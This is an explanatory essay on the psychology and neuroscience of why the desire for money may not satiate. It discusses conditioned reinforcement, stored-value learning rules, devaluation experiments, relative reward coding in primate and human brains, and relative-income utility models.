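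This makes the token experiments harder to interpret. A child who has eaten a lot of one snack may be full or just tired of it. A token that buys several things helps in both cases, because the child can exchange it for something that meets another need or for something different. According to Lloyd and colleagues, therapists often let people choose from a menu of rewards for this reason, even if they don't think of it as preventing habituation. So if general tokens do keep their value longer, variety may explain it as much as the number of needs they serve.

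Habituation also matters for approval, which Skinner classed with money as a generalized reinforcer. His argument suggests that praise should keep its effect in most circumstances, but Lloyd and colleagues expect social rewards such as smiles and praise to wear off quickly. They cite a review which found that people improved less in response to praise during a task if they had been praised beforehand. The reviewed studies could not show whether these people had had enough praise or had only become used to it. If they had become used to it, a different compliment should have worked better than repeating the same one.

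## How a means comes to be wanted for itself

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people connect money so firmly with getting what they want that they come to want money itself. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. If people wanted it only for that, it should lose its appeal once they had met all their needs. But Mill observed that "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it", and can keep growing while the desires for other things fade. He thought people come to want power and fame for themselves through the same association, though these also seem to give some pleasure of their own.

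Mill was defending the view that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness, so the miser, who wants money for itself, was an awkward case for him. He answered that money has become part of the miser's happiness. Having it makes the miser happy, or he thinks it would, and failing to get it makes him unhappy. In *Hedonism*, G. E. Moore called it a glaring contradiction to admit that people desire money for itself while arguing that they desire only pleasure. Mill's observation about misers could be true whoever is right about happiness, but he supported it only by appealing to everyday experience.

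### Motives that outlive their origins

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned the idea into a general theory. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. In another, a miser who learned thrift in poverty goes on hoarding when he is rich. In a third, a businessman who has been secure for years works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans. Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept performing it when full, and factory workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the pace after the incentives ended.

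The psychologist William McDougall objected that if means could turn into motives, the best-practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet people walk and get dressed for the sake of something else. Allport conceded this and replied that a pursuit motivates people only while it is unfinished. A learner wants to drive for the sake of driving, but once he is experienced he drives only to get somewhere. A scholar stays interested because he never runs out of problems.

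Getting rich also has no natural end point, which might be why people don't tire of it. But in his reply Allport does not explain why a rich man would treat money as a scholar treats his subject rather than as a driver treats driving. Other motives could also explain his examples. The businessman may be working for the respect of his rivals, in which case money is still a means.

### Stored value

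Research on learning offers a more exact account of how a conditioned reinforcer, such as a light that regularly comes before food, gains its value. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, uses to explain how people acquire new wants, describes this process:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V(t) is the value of the light on trial t, R(t) is the value of the food that follows, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what the light led it to expect. Suppose the food's value is 10, α is 0.5 and the light's value starts at 0. The first pairing raises the light's value to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. The second raises it to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5, and the next two raise it to 8.75 and about 9.4.

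The rule updates the light's value only when the light appears. If the food becomes worthless while the light is absent, the light keeps its old value. Rigoli calls this a cached, or stored, value. An animal could instead work out the light's value each time from what usually follows it and what that is worth now.

| Event | Stored value of the light | Value worked out afresh |
| --- | --- | --- |
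| Four pairings with food | 9.4 | 10 |
| Food becomes worthless while the light is off | 9.4 | 0 |
| Light appears once and nothing of value follows | 4.7 | 0 |
| The same happens three more times | 0.6 | 0 |

Storing values leads to mistakes of this kind, but it saves effort. Rigoli compares the problem to chess, where nobody can calculate every line of play. Money leads to good things in most situations, so a person who simply seeks money has much less to work out.

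### Working for a cue after its food loses its value

Devaluation lets researchers find out which method an animal is using. They make an outcome worthless, either by feeding the animal until it is full or by pairing the outcome with sickness, and see whether the animal stops trying to get it. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) did this with rats in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. As Rigoli describes the experiment, the rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick. When the rats later got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, they pressed it anyway. They can't have been pressing it from old habit, because they began only after the sugar water had lost its value.

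Two years later Burke, Franz and colleagues reported a similar result in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. Rats learned that a cue signalled flavoured sugar pellets. Half of them were then injected with lithium chloride straight after eating the pellets, until they refused them. The other half were injected on different days. In the test, one lever or chain turned on the cue for one second, and another turned on a control cue. The rats responded more for the cue that had signalled pellets, and those that had come to refuse the pellets did not differ significantly from the rest. The groups were small, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

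Burke and colleagues also played rats a new sound alongside a light that already predicted equally attractive pellets of another flavour, so the sound signalled little except the flavour of the pellets that followed. The rats worked as hard for this sound as for an ordinary cue. A cue can therefore attract an animal as the sign of a particular reward as well as through a value of its own, and money might well do both.

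In a study by Rescorla (1980), which Rigoli also describes, animals learned that a light came before food, and later that a tone came before the light, with no food in this second stage. After the researchers devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the light but still reacted to the tone, which was one step further from the food. This is the most suggestive result for money, which is often several steps away from anything a person eats or drinks.

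Rescorla recorded reactions to a cue, such as salivation, while Parkinson and colleagues recorded work to make a cue appear, so the animals' loss of interest in the light does not necessarily contradict Parkinson and colleagues' findings. Rigoli concludes that the light had value partly as a means to food and partly for itself, while the tone had value only for itself. He points out that nobody has yet tested whether animals would work for the tone after devaluation.

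The rule suggests that a cue like the tone would be hard to keep valuable, because even a value that no longer depends on food can fade if food never comes. Suppose the tone gains its value from the stored value of the light, which starts at 9.4. One pairing raises the tone's value to 4.7, but the light's value also drops to 4.7 because no food followed it. The second pairing therefore adds nothing to the tone's value, and the third lowers it to 3.5.

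### What stored value implies for money

Eating until full is one way to devalue food. If people store the value of money the way these rats stored the value of a cue, they will keep wanting money even when all the needs that first made it valuable are met at once. The explanation based on pooling many needs fails in that case. The Rescorla–Wagner rule also has no term for how much a person already has, so a person should work as hard for the thousandth coin as for the first, unless they learn to treat being rich as a different situation.

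Animals do learn that food is worth little to them when they are full. In an experiment by Balleine (1992), which Rigoli describes, rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry. When the lever no longer gave food, rats that had since eaten their fill pressed it as often as hungry ones. When it did give food, the full rats soon stopped. They had to taste the food while full to learn that they no longer valued it.

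A person who gets rich should learn in the same way. Suppose a pound used to buy things worth 10 to her and now buys extras worth 1. Each time she spends a pound, the stored value of a pound moves halfway towards 1, from 9.4 to 5.2, then 3.1, then 2.0. A lottery winner might keep working for a while because of an old attachment to wages, but the attachment should weaken. So stored value explains why the desire for money outlasts the need for it, but not why the desire would last for life.

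The miser is an even harder case. Animals gradually lose interest in a cue that no longer leads to anything good, a process called extinction. A miser who never spends his coins gets nothing from them, so he should lose interest too, but Mill and Allport both said his desire grows. The coins may still bring him security or other people's respect, but then he is not hoarding them purely for themselves.

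Extinction may also be less complete than it looks. An extinguished reaction to a cue often returns when the animal meets the cue in a different chamber, or after some time has passed. Rigoli thinks acquired wants may return in the same way, but says researchers have not tested this. He also notes that people tend to form their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them, which suggests that some acquired wants are hard to change later.

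The amount of training may matter too. Long training makes animals more likely to keep performing an action after its outcome has lost its value. If the same is true of the value of cues, decades of being paid should produce a very persistent attachment to money. Rigoli says that nobody has tested this either. Holland, Lasseter and Agarwal (2008), in *Amount of training and cue-evoked taste-reactivity responding in reinforcer devaluation*, used a suitable design, pairing one sound with sugar 16 times and another 112 times before devaluing the sugar. But they measured how the rats reacted to the sounds, and testing the idea about money would require measuring whether the rats would work to hear them.

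Going from lights and tones to money is a large step, because adults know what money is for and can work out what another £1,000 would do for them, which a rat cannot do with a light. An earlier model of Rigoli's predicts that money becomes more valuable to someone who has used it in several markets than to someone who has used it in only one. He offers this as an alternative to Skinner's idea about multiple needs, but has only circumstantial evidence for it.

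### Wants copied from other people

Many people want fame without ever having had any, so they cannot have learned to want it from their own rewards. Rigoli proposes that people also adopt the ends they see others pursuing, even if nobody rewards them for it. He calls this imitative incentive learning.

Most of the research that seems to support this has another explanation. In a study by Aarts and colleagues (2004), people who read about someone trying to earn money pursued it more themselves only if they were already interested in it. The story seems to have brought an existing want to mind without creating a new one, and Rigoli himself says the result counts, if anything, against his proposal.

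He considers experiments with plastic discs the best evidence. Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) gave children aged three to five a disc for each correct response in a task, and the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children were doing to earn them. When they worked for discs again, they did better than before.

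Because nobody had ever exchanged the discs for anything in front of the children, Rigoli concludes that the children had come to want them as an end. This seems too strong, since a child who sees an adult handing out discs to others could reasonably suspect that they are good for something, or may not want to be left out. The researchers could not use devaluation to rule this out, because the discs had no known reward to devalue.

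Copying may explain what people want better than it explains why they never have enough. A child who copies a friend's wish for a bicycle will be satisfied with a bicycle. Copying leads to an open-ended want only if the people being copied have an open-ended want themselves or keep wanting new things.

### Tool, drug or game

In *Money as Tool, Money as Drug*, Lea and Webley (2006) compared two explanations of why people want money. According to the tool theory, people want money for what they can get with it. According to the drug theory, money also stimulates motives that evolved for other purposes, much as a drug mimics a natural reward without bringing its benefits. Lea and Webley thought the tool theory left some behaviour unexplained, and suggested that money exploits instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

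The tool theory is difficult to rule out, though. A retired couple who never touch their savings may be using them as insurance, and a man who likes to look at his bank balance may be reassured by what it could buy. The comparison with drugs is also rather loose, because money does bring the benefits people associate with it. To support the drug theory, researchers would need to show that people want money even when it is of no use to them, including as security.

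The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2017) cites experiments that come close to this. In one, by Wittmann and colleagues (2010), people chose between sums of 1 to 24 cents, announced with delays of 2 to 64 seconds. They valued the later sums less, even though they would receive all the money at the end of the session either way. The researchers took this to mean that people valued the announcements for their own sake, like points in a video game, but some participants may just have disliked waiting. In a similar experiment that measured activity in a reward area of the brain, only about half the participants showed any effect of delay.

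Ainslie doubts that stored value can explain wants so far removed from food and comfort. In the laboratory, cues lose their power once they stop predicting a basic reward. Many human pursuits lead to such a reward only after a long delay or with a low probability. If each link in a chain passes on 80 per cent of the value of the next, ten links pass on only 11 per cent. A stamp collector's excitement over a rare misprint would be hard to explain this way.

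Ainslie suggests that people create rewards in their imagination and make them depend on outside events, such as a football result. The events have to be fairly rare and hard to fake, because someone who could reward herself at any moment would soon be bored. Making money suits this purpose well because it is difficult, and because its apparent usefulness gives people a reason to take it seriously. Ainslie mentions people who put more effort than the savings justify into getting the last of the toothpaste out of the tube or finding slightly cheaper petrol.

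On this account, satiation depends on appetite for the game. Easy gains use up the appetite, while risk and opposition build it, so a bored millionaire may recover his interest in money by starting a difficult new business. Ainslie admits that little is known about such appetites and that his conceptual framework still lacks hard data. Without an independent way to measure the appetite, it is hard to see what behaviour would count against the account.

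### Earning more than one can use

In *Overearning*, Hsee and colleagues (2013) tested whether people stop earning when they have enough. Participants could relax and listen to pleasant music, or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They then had a few minutes to eat what they had earned and could not keep the rest. Participants who earned at a high rate ended up with more chocolate than they could eat.

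The participants knew they could not keep the leftovers, so they were not saving for an uncertain future, which is the usual justification for accumulating money. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation. People stopped working for chocolate when they felt tired, not when they had enough.

The experiment does not show that people wanted chocolates for their own sake. Some may have misjudged how many they could eat, or preferred having something to do. Ainslie cites an earlier study (Hsee, Yang and Wang, 2010) in which people preferred prizes that took more effort to get, but only if they had a pretext for seeking them. People also give up little by earning a few chocolates too many, and they might think more carefully about when to stop if continuing meant giving up years of free time.

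### Wanting without liking

Mill held that desiring something for itself is the same as finding the thought of it pleasant. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have challenged this by studying pleasure and motivation in the brain separately. According to the philosophical paper *Liking versus Wanting*, stimulating one small region deep in the brain makes an animal lick its lips more over its food, a sign of pleasure also seen in human infants, but does not make it eat more. Stimulating another region makes the animal eat more and work harder for food, but it shows no more signs of pleasure than before.

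In older experiments, people with electrodes implanted near the corresponding region pressed a button almost continuously to stimulate themselves. They showed little enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press again. Some addicts similarly crave a drug they no longer enjoy and do not expect to enjoy. In a milder case from the paper, its author keeps starting another game of solitaire despite being bored and having decided to stop.

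If wanting and liking can also diverge for money, people could go on pursuing it long after it had stopped making them feel any better. Rigoli's theory is about wanting in this sense, since it deals with what moves people to act. But the evidence that the two can diverge comes mainly from food, drugs, gambling and electrical stimulation. It doesn't show that they diverge in people who keep working for another bonus.

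Ainslie objects to the idea that wanting has nothing to do with reward. If an addict chooses a drug over something he likes, the two must compete on a common scale, so the drug must be rewarding in some way. Ainslie thinks the drug gives a brief reward at the start, followed by a longer period of little or none. People discount delayed rewards steeply over short delays, so they can keep choosing the brief reward even if the activity as a whole is disappointing.

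Part of this disagreement is about words, since Ainslie uses "reward" for what Skinner called a reinforcer, which need not feel good. The rest is about how the experience unfolds over time. If Ainslie is right, a trader who says his bonuses no longer please him may still get a moment's satisfaction when each one arrives, and a survey about his year would probably miss it.

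## How the brain values a reward relative to the alternatives

A trader who receives a £20,000 bonus may be pleased if he expected £10,000 but disappointed if he expected £50,000. Many of the neurons that respond to rewards also depend on context. The same drop of juice can make a neuron fire faster or more slowly, depending on what else the animal might have received. This is called relative coding, because the neuron's response reflects how a reward compares with other available or recent rewards rather than its absolute size. If a person's standard of comparison rises with her income, she might respond to each new gain as strongly as she did to the last, however rich she became.

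Most of the evidence comes from three parts of the brain. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes a "value theory" in which this region represents the values of the options an animal is choosing between. The striatum, deeper in the brain, helps organize movement and process information about rewards. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to prediction errors, firing faster when a reward is better than expected and more slowly when it is worse.

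### Fitting large and small rewards into one range

A neuron can fire only so many times a second, but there is no limit to how large a reward can be. Suppose a neuron fires between 0 and 20 times a second and represents amounts from nothing to £1 million in equal steps. Each extra impulse a second then represents £50,000, so the neuron responds almost identically to a cup of coffee and a new fridge. The brain could use more neurons for larger amounts, but *Deficits in context-dependent adaptive coding of reward in schizophrenia* points out that each neuron would still register small differences imprecisely.

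A better solution is to adjust the scale to the rewards on offer, just as people weigh flour on kitchen scales and lorries on a weighbridge. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, describe this as giving most of a neuron's possible outputs to the most likely rewards.

Range normalization does this by scoring a reward, R, according to where it falls between the smallest and largest rewards in the setting:

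score = (R − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

A reward of 5 scores 0.5 on a range from 0 to 10, but only 0.05 on a range from 0 to 100. The largest reward in either range scores 1.

Divisive normalization divides a reward by some measure of the other rewards. In the version that *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* describes, the divisor is an average of past rewards that gives more weight to recent ones:

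score = R / recent average

Dividing a reward by the average of recent rewards gives a reward of 5 a score of 1 if that average is 5, and 0.1 if it is 50. This score has no upper limit, so a neuron could follow the formula only up to its maximum firing rate. Adding the reward (R) to the divisor removes the problem, because R / (R + recent average) is always below 1.

The two formulas give different results after a single jackpot. With range normalization, a win of 1,000 stretches the range so far that a reward of 5 scores only 0.005, and the score stays there as long as the jackpot counts as part of the range. With divisive normalization, the effect fades over time.

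### Recordings from single neurons

Researchers recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of two macaques that liked raisins best, then apple, then cereal. A picture at the start of each trial showed which food was coming, and each block of trials used only two of the foods. Some neurons fired while the monkey waited for apple if the other food in the block was cereal, but not if it was raisins. Of 65 neurons that distinguished between the foods, 40 depended on the pairing, with 27 responding more to the food the monkey preferred in that pair and 13 to the one it liked less. Nearly all the other 25 responded to raisins or to cereal regardless of the pairing, so the region also carried some fixed information about particular foods.

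The striatum shows a similar mixture. In *Relative reward processing in primate striatum*, Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz found that nearly half of the neurons they studied in macaques responded differently to a reward depending on the other reward in the same block of trials.

Tobler and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons also adjust to the size of the differences between rewards. They showed a monkey pictures, each followed by either of two amounts of juice with equal probability. Because the monkey couldn't tell which amount was coming, the larger one was always more than it expected.

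| Possible amounts (ml) | Average (ml) | Larger amount minus average (ml) | Standard deviation (ml) | Surprise divided by standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 0 or 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 |
| 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The surprise in the last row is ten times as large as in the first, but the neurons responded almost identically in all three cases. Tobler and colleagues suggest that the brain subtracts the expected reward from the actual one and divides the result by a measure of how much rewards vary. At one point they call this measure the variance, but dividing by the variance would make the neurons respond ten times as strongly to the smallest surprise as to the largest. Dividing by the standard deviation or the range fits their results better.

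In another test, 0.15 ml of juice raised the neurons' firing when the other possible amount was 0.05 ml and lowered it when the other possible amount was 0.5 ml. The effect was very clear across the 53 neurons as a group and statistically reliable in 19 individual neurons. A dopamine neuron can therefore fire less when a monkey gets juice if the monkey might have got more.

But the neurons still carried some information about absolute size. They fired more for larger amounts when juice arrived without a picture to predict it. When a picture came first, they responded more strongly to it if it predicted more juice on average, and only their later response to the juice itself was rescaled.

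Padoa-Schioppa discovered in 2009 that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex adapt how they encode value to the range of values on offer, according to his laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes a neuron's firing rate as rising in a nearly straight line with the value of an offer, with a slope equal to the neuron's maximum firing rate divided by the range. If the maximum is 20 impulses a second, the neuron adds 2 impulses a second for each drop of juice when offers run from 0 to 10 drops, but only 0.2 when they run from 0 to 100.

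Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported what looks like the opposite result. A neuron's response to one good usually did not depend on what other goods were available at the same time, and they concluded that the neurons encode economic value instead of relative preference. The findings are compatible if neurons adjust to the range of offers over many trials but not to the alternative on any single trial. In the experiment with raisins, each pairing lasted for a whole block, so the neurons may have had time to adjust. This probably explains some of the conflict, though the experiments also differed in their tasks and in their criteria for selecting neurons to analyze.

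Adaptation is also incomplete. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, changed the range of juice values during each session and found that neurons adapted only partly to both the maximum and the minimum. When other researchers changed the spread of juice amounts but kept the average the same, only a quarter of the value-coding neurons in this region changed their sensitivity significantly. In rats, *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports that about 15 per cent of neurons responded more strongly after an unrewarded trial, as divisive normalization predicts.

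### Imaging the human brain

Researchers have used brain imaging to look for the same effect in people choosing between sums of money. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* reports an experiment in which people chose between a fixed payment now and a varying payment later. The values of the later payments covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. Activity in a network that included the lower part of the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose more steeply with value in the narrow condition, as range normalization predicts.

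Rescaling helps with learning as well as choosing. If a person's payments usually vary by £20, she learns very little from one that is £5 higher than expected, but if they usually vary by £1, she has reason to think something has changed. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* describes earlier work by the same researchers in which people learned faster when rewards varied less. Activity in the midbrain and the lower striatum was sensitive to the same scaling.

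If the brain rescaled outcomes completely to their context, it could not tell a small loss in bad times from a large gain in good times. *Partial Adaptation of Obtained and Observed Value Signals* (2016) tested how far this rescaling, or adaptation, goes by scanning people during blocks of gains and blocks of losses. Frontal areas and the striatum adapted to outcomes people received themselves, and other regions adapted to outcomes they saw someone else receive. In both cases the adaptation was incomplete, so the activity still showed whether an outcome came from a gain block or a loss block. The scans also showed some signals that did not adapt at all.

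Each point in a brain scan averages over a very large number of neurons, so partial adaptation in a scan could mean that every neuron adapts partly, or that some adapt completely and others not at all. The recordings from monkeys suggest that both happen.

### Learning a value in one setting and using it in another

Relative coding can help people learn to avoid losses. Someone who avoids losing £10 receives nothing, but if the average outcome in that setting is a loss of £5, receiving nothing is £5 better than average, so it can act as a reward and strengthen the choice that led to it. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, studied how context changes value signals when people learn from rewards and from punishments.

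Valuing rewards relative to the alternatives also helps people learn when the stakes are small. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, people learned by trial and error which options were better, with €1 at stake in some settings and €0.10 in others. If they had stored absolute values, they should have done much worse when only €0.10 was at stake. The gap was smaller than that, which makes sense if people assign about the same value to the better option in each setting.

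Relative valuation causes problems when someone compares options from different settings. Suppose a woman learns in one setting that option A pays 10 and option B pays 0, and in another that C pays 100 and D pays 40. The relative scores in the table are range-normalized within each setting. The mixed scores give equal weight to the relative score and to the absolute payment divided by 100.

| Option | Payment | Relative score | Mixed score |
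| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 0.2 |

If she stores only relative scores, she prefers A to D, although A is worth 30 less, and has no preference between A and C. With mixed scores she ranks A and C correctly, but she still prefers A to D whenever the relative score's weight, w, is more than about 23 per cent, because w + 0.1(1 − w) is greater than 0.4(1 − w) when w is greater than 0.3/1.3.

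People made this mistake in a later test in the same experiment. They often preferred an option that had been the better one in its original setting to a more valuable option that had been the worse one in its own. A mixture of relative and absolute values explained their choices. People who gave more weight to relative values did better in the settings with €0.10 at stake but worse in the later test.

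Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, combined a similar test with brain imaging. When people suddenly faced new combinations of options, their choices did not match the values a standard learning model would have stored. Klein and colleagues trace the errors to relative values learned in the striatum.

People probably make these mistakes only when they have to learn from experience what an option is worth. Hardly anyone would choose 10 over 40 after seeing the two numbers side by side. Salaries are stated as numbers, but people have to judge from experience how pleasant a job or neighbourhood is. Someone who used to be the best-treated member of a badly treated team might therefore misjudge whether she was happier in that job than in her current one, and still know exactly which paid more.

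### Reaching a goal as the reward

The same errors could arise without any rescaling. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, note that getting $1 feels much better when the possibilities were $0 and $1 than when they were $1 and $10. They propose that people set themselves goals, and that reaching a goal is itself rewarding. If the goal is to get the best outcome available, getting $1 achieves it only in the first case.

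The two accounts are hard to tell apart when each setting has two options. If reaching the goal scores 1 and missing it scores 0, options A and C score 1 and B and D score 0, as they do under range normalization. Both kinds of model fit people's choices adequately, so the mistakes described above are not enough to show that the brain rescales rewards.

A third option would help distinguish range normalization from a model in which only the best outcome counts as reaching the goal. Suppose one setting has options worth 0, 50 and 100, and another has options worth 50 and 100. Under range normalization, the 50 scores 0.5 in the first setting and 0 in the second, so people who later choose between the two 50s should prefer the first. If only the best outcome counts, both score 0 and people should have no preference. Adding in absolute values would not change either prediction, since both options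 are worth 50. But a model in which people get partial credit for coming close to the goal would still be hard to distinguish from range normalization.

The accounts also have different implications for satiation. If reaching a goal rewards people, a person who has reached hers gets no further reward until she sets and reaches another. Whether she ever has enough then depends on how she chooses her goals, a question Juechems and Summerfield left open in their proposal about learned set points.

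### Recovering absolute value

Rescaling doesn't have to distort choices if the brain can undo it. Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions in which monkeys chose between two juices. Between the two blocks of each session, the researchers doubled or halved the range of amounts offered for one juice.

Suppose offers of juice A go up to 2 drops and offers of juice B up to 5. One drop of A and 2.5 drops of B are then each halfway up their range. If the monkey simply compared firing rates, it would treat one drop of A as worth 2.5 drops of B. Doubling the range of B to 10 drops would make one drop of A worth 5 drops of B, even though the monkey's tastes had not changed. By changing the ranges, an experimenter could give the monkey almost any preference.

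The monkeys' preferences hardly changed. The relative value of the juices differed between the blocks by an average factor of 1.006, but it should have differed by a factor of 2 if the monkeys had compared uncorrected firing rates. Rustichini and colleagues infer that a later stage of the decision corrects for the range. In the example, 2.5 drops of B score 0.5 before the change and 0.25 after it. Multiplying each score by its range recovers the original amount, since 0.5 × 5 and 0.25 × 10 both equal 2.5.

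Even if the brain reverses the adaptation, adapting makes choices more accurate, because neurons are noisy and a steeper slope makes similar offers easier to tell apart. Rustichini and colleagues found that monkeys chose less consistently when the range was wide. The monkeys lost about 5 per cent of the available value, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the better offer and 100 per cent means choosing at random. Rustichini and colleagues calculated that the loss would rise to 15 per cent if the monkeys were half as sensitive to differences in value, and to 55 per cent if they were a tenth as sensitive. On this account, rescaling keeps the monkeys' comparisons accurate, and there is no need to suppose that it makes them any keener on juice.

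The correction may not be immediate or complete. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that if it lags behind the adaptation, people's choices could be biased for a while. This might explain some effects of how an offer is worded or which number people hear first. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that monkeys' utility functions, which describe how much they value different amounts, adapt to the rewards they have been getting.

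Researchers also have not established how the correction works. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* calls the stable preferences puzzling and offers another possibility, that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex construct a value from separate pieces of information, such as possible gains and losses, instead of receiving a finished value and passing it on.

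### From relative coding to endless wanting

The argument that relative coding prevents satiation is easiest to see with divisive normalization. Suppose a man's payments have averaged 10 and then rise to 20, and his average moves halfway towards each new payment.

| Payment | Recent average beforehand | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 18.75 | 1.07 |

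By the fourth payment, the rise has lost nearly all its effect. To score 2 every time, he would need payments of 20, 30, 45 and 67.5, each 50% larger than the last. Prediction errors work in much the same way, since a reward a person has come to expect no longer produces one. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* suggests that dopamine signals may directly help maximize the value a person gets, but says that researchers still have to work out how the signals affect behaviour.

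A want can lack a satiation point even though the brain's response to any one reward is limited. Neurons can fire only so fast, so a billionaire's latest gain cannot produce a response above the maximum. But if each rise in income produces the same modest response, a person has as much reason to seek the tenth as the first.

A much bigger problem is that most of this evidence comes from animals working for food and juice, which do satiate. Juechems and Summerfield note that researchers typically end the experiment when a monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work. The recordings therefore mostly show how neurons rank one drop of juice against another while the animal still wants it.

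In experiments that continue as the animal becomes full, the value signal falls. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys choose between bundles that each contained two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, their choices showed some rewards losing value faster than others, and the responses of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex followed the same pattern. The region that adapts to the range of rewards is therefore also sensitive to satiety. Relative coding cannot by itself explain why people feel they have enough food but not enough money. At most, it might sustain the desire for money because no bodily fullness interrupts it.

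Relative coding can also make people content with little. If the man's payments later fall from 20 back to 10, his score drops to about 0.5 but climbs back towards 1 as he gets used to the lower amount. He could then enjoy a rise to 12. The same mechanism would let someone used to very little enjoy a small gain as much as a rich person enjoys a large one.

Someone whose brain stored only relative values would have little reason to get richer. Suppose the best-paid work in her village pays £100 a week and the best-paid work in the city pays £1,000. Her brain would give both wages the same value, because each is the highest in its setting, so she would have no reason to move to the city. To want to move, she has to compare the wages on a common scale, which requires the absolute information that complete adaptation would remove. Partial adaptation leaves enough of that information for her to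 prefer the city, and may also explain why the city wage seems ordinary after a while.

If she can recover how much £1,000 is worth to her, she can also notice when another £1,000 would buy nothing she wants, and could then stop seeking more money. Relative coding may make this lack of benefit harder to feel, but the monkeys' stable preferences suggest that she could still act on it.

A reward's relative value also depends on which rewards make up the range. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the range, and neurons adapt to it within a session. A person thinking about her salary might compare it with what she earned last year, what she hoped to earn by now, the jobs she sees advertised or what her colleagues are paid. If her salary is the highest figure in that range, range normalization gives it the maximum score of 1, leaving no room for improvement until a larger figure enters the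 range.

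## Other people's income as the standard of comparison

Economists study comparisons with colleagues and neighbours by adding other people's income to the formula for a person's utility, which is a measure of how well off she is. Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, set out a common version. Leaving aside leisure and personal circumstances, and taking the average income of the people she compares herself with as the standard, it is

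utility = a × ln(own income) + b × ln(own income / average income)

The constant a measures how much she benefits from what her income buys, and b measures how much she benefits from being ahead of others. The table shows how her utility changes when incomes double, assuming the group is large enough that her own income barely affects the average.

| Whose income doubles | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0.5 | a = 0, b = 0.5 |
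| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hers alone | +0.69 | +1.04 | +0.35 |
| Everyone's | +0.69 | +0.69 | 0 |
| Everyone's except hers | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

Suppose she already has everything she wants to buy, so a is zero. However rich she is, she still gains 0.35 each time her income doubles relative to the average. The people she compares herself with are in the same position, so each has a reason to seek more, but they gain nothing if all their incomes rise together. If the average grows by 2 per cent a year and her income stays the same, the average doubles in 35 years and she is 0.35 worse off.

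Clark and colleagues also consider a version in which the benefit of consumption levels off. They say the value of extra status never approaches zero, because the standard rises along with a person's own income. If status is measured with a logarithm, this is true of percentage rises in income but not of extra pounds. A 10 per cent rise that nobody else gets always adds 0.095 × b through status. Each extra pound adds less as income grows, but the amount never reaches zero, so there is no satiation point.

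Using a logarithm, though, assumes from the start that people always gain from getting further ahead of others. If they mind being behind but gain nothing from being further ahead, their desire to keep up with others has a limit.

### Neighbours and rank

If b is positive, people on the same income should be less happy where others earn more. Luttmer (2005) tested this in *Neighbors as Negatives*, using a survey that followed 8,944 people in couples in the United States over six years from 1987 and asked them to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Those whose neighbours earned more were less happy than others with the same income, and a rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as a similar fall in their own income. In the formula, own income has an effect of a + b and average income has an effect of −b, so if the two effects are about equal in size, a is close to zero.

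Living among rich people can also be bad for reasons other than envy. Clark and colleagues mention that a general rise in income may push up prices, which would make someone on a fixed income worse off even if she never compared herself with her neighbours.

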